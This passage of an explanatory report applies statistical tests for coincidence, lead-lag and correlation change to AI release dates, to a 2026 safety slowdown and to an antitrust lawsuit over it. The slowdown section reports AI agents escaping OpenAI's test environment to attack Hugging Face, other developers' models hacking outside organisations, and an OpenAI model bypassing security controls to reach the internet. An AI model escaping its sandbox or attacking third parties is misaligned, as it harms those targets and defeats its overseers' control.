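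$$n_A\,n_B\,\frac{2w+1}{T}$$

If two developers each make six releases a year on independent random dates, the expected number of release pairs, one from each developer, that fall within three days of each other is 36 × 7/365 = 0.69. Five such developers form ten pairs of companies, so the expected total is about 7.

| Developers with six releases a year (constructed) | Expected pairs within three days | Chance of at least one such pair | Number of pairs that chance reaches less than 5% of the time |
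|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 87% | 6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 12 |

If companies launch only on weekdays, the expected number of pairs of launches within three days of each other hardly changes, but same-day launches become 40% more common because launches are spread over 261 days a year instead of 365.

Actual release rates are higher. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, OpenAI released 14 major models between 1 January and 18 November 2026, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. That makes 713 pairs of models from different companies. In about 15 of those pairs, the two releases would fall within three days of each other by chance alone.

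OpenAI and Anthropic also shared a launch day on 22 September, when they released the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). How surprising two shared launch days are depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI launched some of its 14 models together, so it had at most 12 launch days. If each company had 12 launch days falling at random across 230 weekdays, they would share two or more about 13% of the time. Sullivan (2026) counts only flagship models in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, with eight from Anthropic and six from OpenAI by late September. If both shared days involved flagship releases from each company, the probability is only about 3%.

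The February launches were minutes apart, which is less likely than sharing a day. If launches can happen at any time in an eight-hour working day, the chance of at least one pair within 30 minutes of each other during the year is about 7%. If both companies usually launch in the same two-hour slot, the chance is about 24%. Either figure is weaker evidence of coordination if it was calculated after someone noticed the coincidence, because a near-simultaneous launch by any other pair of companies would have attracted attention too.

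Busy seasons also produce coincidences. If developers released two-thirds of their models in one-third of the year, the expected number of near-coincidences would be 50% higher than if releases were evenly spread. For five developers, it would rise from about 7 to about 10.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists launches by Anthropic on 9 November, Google on 10, 12 and 18 November, Alibaba on 16 November and OpenAI on 17 November. The programmer Willison (2026) adds Meta's Muse Ember, launched on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These seven launches form 18 pairs between different companies, and in 8 of them the launches were no more than three days apart. If the launches were scattered at random over a whole year, an average of 0.35 pairs would be that close. If they were scattered at random over the eight weekdays from 9 to 18 November, the average would be 9.6.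 The launches were therefore concentrated in those ten days, but they weren't unusually close together within them.

Even the release dates are debatable. Willison notes that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon for some cybersecurity specialists two weeks before opening it to everyone else on 10 November. Using the earlier date would remove two of the eight near-coincidences, so an analyst should choose a definition of release before counting them.

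### Shifting the dates

Neuroscientists have a well-developed method for distinguishing exact alignment from shared busy periods. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Two cells may both fire rapidly because the same stimulus excites them, and some of their spikes will then coincide even if neither cell affects the other. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* describes how to estimate the number of these coincidences without knowing the firing rates. The researcher moves each spike of one cell by a small random amount and counts the coincidences again. This destroys exact alignment but preserves slower changes in activity.

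The same null model works for release dates. The analyst randomly shifts each of one developer's release dates by up to a week, counts the same-day launches, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of shifted calendars with at least as many same-day launches as the real one. A busy November stays busy in nearly every shifted calendar, so it can't produce a significant result on its own.

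A variant divides the year into fixed blocks and redraws each date within its block. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) shows that this gives exact p-values for any test statistic. Under the null model, all arrangements with the same number of releases in each block are equally likely, including the real calendar. The real calendar therefore falls among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time, even in a small sample.

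Each block length defines a different null model. In a constructed example, A and B each release one model per week in the same four weeks, and in three of those weeks they release on the same weekday.

| Length of block | Chance that two releases in a block share a weekday | Chance of at least three shared weekdays in four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1/5 | 2.7% |
| Two weeks | 1/10 | 0.4% |
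| Four weeks | 1/20 | 0.05% |

Longer blocks make the same dates look more remarkable, but using them means assuming that every week in a block was an equally good time to launch. A trade fair in one week of a four-week block could therefore cause a rejection.

OpenAI and Anthropic launched in the same fortnight but on different days at least twice in 2026. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and in November the gap was eight days. If fortnights are counted from 5 January, the two companies have two shared launch days in four shared fortnights, which has a probability of about 5%. One more shared fortnight without a shared day would raise this to 8%, and there probably was one, since near misses get less press coverage. If the fortnights start a week later, the launches in the April and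 November pairs fall in different fortnights, and the probability drops to 1%. The result is weak evidence because it depends so much on when the fortnights start.

Moving dates independently can also create unrealistic calendars. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* found that shifting each spike separately, a widely used method, can produce false positives, and that shifting whole trials was the most robust method it compared. For developers, separate shifts might put two of a company's flagship launches on consecutive days, which it would normally avoid. Shifting all of a company's dates by the same amount keeps its usual spacing. But with two companies, shifts of up to five weekdays in either direction allow only 11 calendars, so the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or 9%. Shifting each quarter's releases by a separate amount gives 11⁴ = 14,641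 calendars a year and preserves most of the spacing.

### Why launches might really align

A rejection means that something aligned the launches more closely than the length of the window alone would explain. That could be coordination or a common driver with a fixed date, such as an industry conference or the day a cloud company makes new chips available to several customers. The February launches came three days before the Super Bowl, the American football final, during which OpenAI advertised its Codex app. Any company that wanted attention before that weekend had a reason to launch in the same few days.

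Developers may also time launches to respond to a rival, which is parallel conduct. The public evidence is mostly indirect. Sullivan quotes Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that AI companies set release dates to keep market share, secure business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to go public within a year, which gives them similar reasons to release impressive models around the same time. But Chandrasekaran is an outsider, and neither his opinion nor these shared incentives document how any company chose a particular date.

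OpenAI's "code red" after the release of Gemini 3 is better evidence that rivals affect each other. Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 147* says that OpenAI was reportedly shelving work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, and that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. But this isn't evidence that rivals affect each other's launch dates, because a company can change its priorities without moving a launch.

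Prices are a stronger hint of a reaction in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same. TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" with its new models. OpenAI may plausibly have set its price in response, but it might have planned to release the model on 17 November anyway.

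Internal schedules would be the best evidence that one developer's launch affected another's timing. If managers had planned to launch a finished model in late November but moved the date forward on the day a rival announced its own, the announcement would clearly have affected the date. Without such records, an analyst can check which developer tends to launch second. If developer B reacts to developer A, B's launches should cluster shortly after A's rather than shortly before. In a constructed example, B launches second in eight of ten pairs of closely timed launches. If neither developer influenced the other, B would launch second at least that often about 5.5% of the time. If B instead tried to launch ahead of A, it would tend to go first. Launches only minutes apart reveal little about who reacted to whom.

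### What a delay suggests

Lead-lag tests extend this reasoning to regular series by comparing one developer's indicator with another's in a later period. If *x* is A's quarterly change and *y* is B's, a simple version is

$$y_t = \phi_0 + \phi_1\,y_{t-1} + \theta\,x_{t-1} + u_t$$

A positive θ means A's last change helps predict B's next one, even after allowing for B's own last change. Economists call this Granger causality, a misleading name because the test establishes only prediction.

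Two developers that respond to the same driver at different speeds will also pass the test. In a constructed example, a new generation of chips becomes available. A puts its chips to work at once, whereas B needs an extra quarter to install them:

$$x_t = F_t + e_t, \qquad y_t = F_{t-1} + n_t$$

The driver and both noise terms have variance 1 and are independent over time. A's and B's changes in the same quarter are uncorrelated, but A's change has a correlation of 0.5 with B's change a quarter later, because both contain $F_{t-1}$. The regression gives a θ of 0.5, while B's past changes don't help predict A's. A therefore appears to lead B, even though B would have made the same progress without A.

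If the analyst has measured the driver exactly, including it in the regression solves the problem by reducing θ to zero. If the measurement's error variance is half the driver's variance, θ falls only to 0.25. It's therefore worth finding out how long each developer takes to install chips or test a finished model.

Delays in stock market reactions can have a mundane cause. When Hong Kong's market crashed in October 1997, Latin American exchanges were closed, so any reaction there appeared in the next day's returns. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, therefore compared two-day average returns. Using longer periods also helps with AI developers, but it hides the order of events within each period, which a lead-lag test needs.

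Short delays between launches also often occur by chance. OpenAI had at most 12 launch days up to 18 November, spaced at least 27 days apart on average. If those days had fallen at random, about a quarter of Anthropic's launches would have been followed by an OpenAI launch within eight days. The delays of seven days in April and eight in November are therefore unremarkable on their own.

Searching for the best delay creates more false alarms. An analyst who tries delays of up to two quarters in either direction calculates five correlations for each pair of developers, or 50 for five developers. Even if none of the developers' indicators were related, two or three of those correlations would be significant at the 5% level.

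### When correlation rises after an event

Observers may suspect that developers began to coordinate after a particular event, such as a serious accident or a joint statement. One test is to compare the correlation between the developers' indicators before and after the event. Economists used this test for years to study financial crises. They defined contagion as a strengthening of the links between markets after a shock, and took rising correlations as a sign of it. But Forbes and Rigobon showed that correlations rise in turbulent periods even when the links stay the same.

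Let *x* be the source of the shocks and *y* an indicator that responds to it:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The noise ε is independent of *x* and has the same variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ throughout. In calm periods, *x* has variance σ² and its correlation with *y* is ρ. The squared correlation is the share of *y*'s variance that comes from *x*, so the variance due to *x* divided by the variance due to noise is

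$$\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

After the event, the variance of *x* grows to (1 + δ)σ². Nothing else on the right-hand side changes, so the whole ratio grows by the same factor. Writing ρ* for the new correlation,

$$\frac{\rho^{*2}}{1-\rho^{*2}} = (1+\delta)\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \rho^* = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\delta}{1+\delta\rho^2}}$$

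Suppose that the calm correlation is 0.40 and the variance of *x* grows fivefold, so δ is 4. The ratio rises from 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 to 0.95, and the correlation becomes √(0.95/1.95) = 0.70. The link β is exactly as strong as before. To reverse the effect, the analyst solves the formula for ρ:

$$\rho = \frac{\rho^*}{\sqrt{1+\delta\,(1-\rho^{*2})}}$$

Forbes and Rigobon applied this correction to three crises. For each one, they tested whether other markets' correlations with the market where the crisis began were significantly higher during the turmoil than over the full period.

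| Crisis | Other markets tested | Significant increases before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| Mexico, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| United States, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

For example, the correlation between Hong Kong and the Netherlands was 0.35 over the full period and 0.74 in the month after the crash, but the correction reduced the post-crash figure to 0.40. The markets had been closely linked all along, and larger shocks made the links more visible. The journal version, Forbes and Rigobon (2002), also finds virtually no increase in correlations after the correction.

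The main criticism of the correction is that it assumes *y* responds equally to every movement in *x*, although some of Hong Kong's extra variance may have been purely local. *Correlation Analysis of Financial Contagion* argues that the earlier tests depend on an arbitrary assumption about the size of such local shocks. In a later paper, *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia report that existing tests could not reject the hypothesis of unchanged links for 16 of 17 countries after the Hong Kong crash. Their own test found contagion in at least five.

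A constructed example shows how the correction can hide a stronger link. Two markets respond equally to a world factor with variance 2/3, and each has local noise with variance 1, so their correlation is 0.40. In a crisis, the factor's variance doubles, and local turmoil brings the first market's total variance to five times its earlier level. If the links were unchanged, the correlation should fall to 0.30, because most of the new variance is local. Suppose it rises to 0.60 instead. The correction reduces this to 0.32, below the original 0.40, so the analyst concludes that the link has not strengthened.

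An unmeasured common driver can cause the opposite error, which may be more likely with AI developers. Suppose two developers respond equally to the driver, with the same variances as before. If the driver's variance grows fivefold and the developers' own noise stays the same, the correlation between them rises from 0.40 to 0.77. (The 0.70 figure is for the correlation between a developer and the driver itself.) An analyst who can't observe the driver has to base the correction on one developer's variance, which has grown only 2.6-fold, so the corrected correlation is 0.60. The developers therefore appear more closely linked than before, although neither affects the other and their exposures to the driver have not changed.

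Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged that unobserved common shocks or mutual influence could bias their correction, but cited preliminary work suggesting that the effect on their results was small. Rigobon was more pessimistic in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016). Standard methods, including correlations and event studies, are biased when the analysis leaves out a common shock or when influence runs both ways, and the bias changes with the size of the shocks. An analyst can therefore mistake a change in the bias for a change in the link between the series. Rigobon concludes that no single technique solves the whole problem.

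If the links are stable, however, changes in variance can help estimate them. Two developers' indicators have two variances and one covariance, so a calm period and a turbulent one provide six numbers. If there is no common driver, there are also six unknowns: the influence of each developer on the other, and the variance of each developer's own shocks in each period. The analyst can solve for all six if the two developers' shock variances don't change in the same proportion. An unmeasured common driver adds three unknowns: its variance in each period and the developers' relative exposure to it. Adding periods doesn't help, because each one brings three new numbers but also three new variances to estimate.

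Crises are also short, and *Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001) warns that the crisis period usually contains few observations, which seriously weakens the test. Even after correction, the average correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.22 before the crisis to 0.32 in the month of turmoil. The lack of statistically significant increases is therefore weaker evidence that the links were unchanged than the table suggests.

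An analyst studying AI developers might have ten quarterly scores before an event and four after it. Under Fisher's transformation, a rise in correlation from 0.40 to 0.77 would be only 0.6 standard errors, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 47 quarters on each side. The correction would also be very imprecise, because with four normally distributed observations, the 95% confidence interval for a variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate.

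## The 2026 slowdown as a test case

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training, testing or releasing models for safety reasons. On 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed slower development. Six days later, four of the companies' customers sued, alleging an illegal agreement. The episode provides too few observations for most statistical tests, but the companies explained their actions publicly on known dates, which helps to separate the possible causes.

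### The sequence of pauses

The slowdown began with a security failure in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, slowing other development and stopping work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

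KTVU lists similar failures at other developers by date of disclosure. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company because the security firm Irregular had misconfigured a test. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. In response to its security problems, Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

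In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks. In the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, and they do not propose a deal between their employers.

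On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wanted developers to give outside evaluators employee-like access, developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Of these measures, Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access.

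Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

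Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and gained internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the next day six companies signed the voluntary accord with the White House.

Anthropic's training delay became news on 30 November, when Amodei said the first stage of training for the next model would start in January instead of November. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in its prospectus of 26 October, about a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. An analyst who used the November date would place the decision at least five weeks too late.

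| When it became public | Developer | What it held back | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both already on sale | US government directive |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Intrusions during its own tests |
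| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Model gained internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | Protection against theft; no incident |

The first three came before Amodei's essay. No comparable training pause at Google or SpaceXAI seems to have become public, although both are defendants in the lawsuit.

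Meanwhile, releases continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By the count cited earlier, the company released 12 major models in the first 322 days of 2026. At an even pace, it would have released about 2.5 of them in the 67 days after the essay, and it released at least three.

### What could have caused the pauses

Security incidents fit the dates best. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's followed the discovery of its own intrusions, and OpenAI stopped training again after another escape. Models becoming good enough at hacking to break out of tests would be a common driver, because these companies build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so several of them would have incidents within a few months.

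The incidents were less clustered than the news about them. Google's happened in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Someone who dated the incidents by when they were disclosed would conclude that Google's problems followed OpenAI's.

But incidents don't explain every decision. Google had incidents and apparently kept training. Ortutay reported that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had led to Anthropic's delay. Amodei's September essay urged every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own failure. If Anthropic delayed its training partly because of what had gone wrong at OpenAI, then one developer influenced another, which is closer to coupling.

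A shared evaluation contractor could have caused the incidents themselves. If one firm had set up faulty tests for several developers, their models could all have reached the internet in the same months without any change in the models' behaviour. However, KTVU mentions Irregular only in connection with Meta, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that OpenAI was running. A list of who configured each test would show whether a shared contractor was responsible.

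Competition should have discouraged the companies from slowing down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no developer wants to slow down first, because its rivals can use the time to win customers, investors and researchers. It adds that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without them. If this argument is right, a pause at one developer would give the others a reason to keep going.

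Safety practices can spread by imitation, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices had attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He has an interest in this account, since it is his justification for building frontier models. But it fits OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators, which was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training, and it would make that promise parallel conduct.

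Government pressure explains the June withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reports that a US directive required Anthropic to obtain approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, and that Anthropic took both models offline the same evening. Government pressure is a poor explanation for what came later, because the Trump administration opposed the September proposal, and the president called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI had paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the companies signed the accord on 29 September.

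That leaves open coordination. The companies were certainly talking. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. They also read each other's proposals. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each new threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI proposed such thresholds on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay. The timing looks coordinated, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that 30 November was also ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, which would have been a natural date for OpenAI anyway.

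If there was an agreement to slow down, its members would have wanted to know whether the others were complying. The Ticino road builders met weekly and could punish cheats, but OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). As a defendant, OpenAI had a reason to say this. Still, outsiders can do little to check anyone's compliance. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic's own documents show when it had planned to start training and when it will. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author nevertheless believes that something moved. Embedded evaluators could verify such dates, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given them the promised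 full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

The incidents therefore probably explain the August pauses and OpenAI's pause in late September. Anthropic's training delay is the most likely to have resulted from the public discussion, but Amodei could just as well have been acting on his own argument.

### What the tests can detect so far

The dates of the pauses allow a simple test of whether Amodei's essay made a difference. Leaving out the June withdrawal, two pauses became public in the 63 days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face (11 July) to the essay, and three in the 79 days from the essay to 30 November. If the essay had no effect and pauses were equally likely at any time, each of the five had a 79/142 = 56% chance of falling in the later period. The expected number in that period is then 2.8, close to the actual three.

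This is weak evidence against an effect, because the test had little power to detect one. Even if all five events had come after the essay, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 0.56⁵, or about 5.5%. OpenAI's two decisions in late September were only days apart and may have had the same cause, so there are arguably only four independent events.

The result also depends on the starting date. Tom's Hardware reports that the lawsuit dates the coordination to July, when the open letter appeared. It says the laboratories signed the letter, but the signatories were employees. If coordination began on 28 July, the date of Reece's post about the letter, all five pauses came afterwards, but chance alone would produce that about half the time, since 125 of the 142 days fall after 28 July.

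Public capability indices show no slowdown. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, at the top of the earlier range of 13 to 16. But Astra came out nine days before Amodei's essay, so its score can't reflect an agreement made on the day of the essay. METR's assessments of October and November don't suggest a slowdown either.

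A real slowdown would probably not be visible yet. In a constructed example, four insiders' growth halves on 12 September, from 15 index points a year to 7.5, while four outsiders continue as before. By 30 November, the insiders are only

$$7.5 \times \frac{79}{365} \approx 1.6$$

points below their old trends. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 2.1 points, even when the analyst knows every trend exactly. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to reach 2.8 × 2.1 = 5.9 points, which would take more than nine months.

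Anthropic's delay is even harder to see. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.7 points, and the effect can't appear until Anthropic releases the model it plans to start training in January. A rapid underlying acceleration would also hide restraint. If a developer's natural pace had doubled from 15 points a year to 30 and it then held back half of its progress, its public scores would stay on the old trend.

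Unreleased models could cause the opposite error, making development appear to slow when it hasn't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk as saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public products.

The other methods do no better with these data. Ecology's comparison of shared booms and gaps requires many quarters of data, and fewer than three months passed between the essay and the end of November. Subtracting a common factor would also remove the effect of an agreement that slowed all developers equally. An insider-outsider comparison would need outsiders unaffected by the slowdown, but Meta signed the accord and delayed a model, and Chinese developers may learn from American ones. Measuring residual correlations between pairs, or comparing correlations before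 and after an event, requires several new scores per developer. For now, the useful evidence is in documents and testimony, which a court would also examine.

### When similar conduct becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Plaintiffs therefore have to show an agreement, though it need not be written or secret.

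In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court decided how much plaintiffs must allege for a conspiracy case to proceed. Telephone and internet subscribers had accused the large regional telephone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of each other's territories. Their complaint relied mainly on the companies' similar behavior. The Court held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough, since each company had its own reasons to behave that way. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. The subscribers had also quoted a chief executive who said that entering another company's territory might make quick money but would not be right, but the Court didn't think this suggested an agreement.

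Lawyers call evidence of coordination beyond the parallel conduct itself "plus factors". Typical examples are communication between rivals and conduct that would hurt a company unless the others did the same. A chip shortage could make four developers slow down together, but it would not produce messages in which they promised each other to slow down.

Statements about the competitive harm of pausing could support either side in the AI case. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Plaintiffs might argue that no company would accept this harm unless it expected its rivals to accept it too. But a working agreement would have removed much of the harm, because rivals would have paused at the same time. OpenAI also had an obvious reason of its own to pause,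 since one of its models had just escaped its controls.

Share prices don't settle the point. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, which might mean investors expected rivals to slow down too. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the shares at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them.

A plan proposed in public can still become an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. The letter named all eight as recipients. Although there was no direct evidence of a deal among the distributors, the Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and then took part in it.

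### The allegations in *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and damages of three times their proven losses.

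The plaintiffs claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs say that Altman, Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all confirmed their agreement on the day the essay appeared.

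Much of the argument concerns the request for a waiver. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed the talks between the companies. The plaintiffs reply that Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency has compelled the conduct. In their view, asking for a waiver shows that the companies understood the plan as coordination, and going ahead without one shows intent.

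Altman's full sentence weakens this reading. After welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, he said that OpenAI needn't wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could consist of tests and outside evaluators, with no limit on the speed of development. Lehane likewise spoke of talks about safety and said that these required no waiver. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman had also written that pacing was already a major topic within OpenAI. This suggests that OpenAI might have slowed down without the talks with rivals. But the internal discussions took place in the same weeks as those talks, so the talks could also have had an influence.

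The plaintiffs' best evidence is the essay, which proposed limits on the rate of AI progress, something these companies compete on. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. The case lacks a common term that all four accepted, such as a date, a threshold or a maximum rate, and clear evidence that each then did what the others expected. Musk's three-word reply doesn't contain such a term. By contrast, the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received a definite request and largely carried it out.

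The day after the filing, the four companies had not responded to CBS News and no court had tested the allegations, so these early accounts give only the plaintiffs' side. The companies could argue that each made its own decisions for its own safety reasons, and that American law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Amodei's essay was partly an appeal to the government. That protection would not cover a private promise among developers to slow down before any law existed.

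Good intentions are a less promising defence. According to Stan, the complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar view in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that justification.

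Private plaintiffs must also show that an agreement harmed them. The subscribers say slower development makes their subscriptions less valuable. But the companies kept improving their products, and four days after the filing, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models. The subscribers would need evidence that these products would have been even better or cheaper without an agreement, and the capability indices don't yet provide it.

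### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Critics in Washington suspect an exemption would mainly protect the largest developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that supports his view. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

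Other officials argue that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He also said that companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, also considered the existing framework sufficient and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, focused more on enforcement and stressed that AI has no exemption from laws against dangerous or defective products.

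These views conflict less with Amodei's request than they seem to, because "safety cooperation" covers very different activities. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. OpenAI telling Anthropic how its agents had escaped from a test would be close to what the agencies had in mind. An agreement to train no larger model before March would be quite different. According to the Mondaq article, the 2014 statement concerned technical information, not output or strategic plans, and doesn't necessarily resolve whether companies may agree on development pace, capabilities or release timing.

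Holland & Knight warn that an agreement on pace could count as restricting output or slowing innovation. Existing law offers only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit damages for joint research ventures that register with the government, but it doesn't give competitors general permission to slow development of their separate products. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer would reduce the risk of a government case but wouldn't stop customers from suing.

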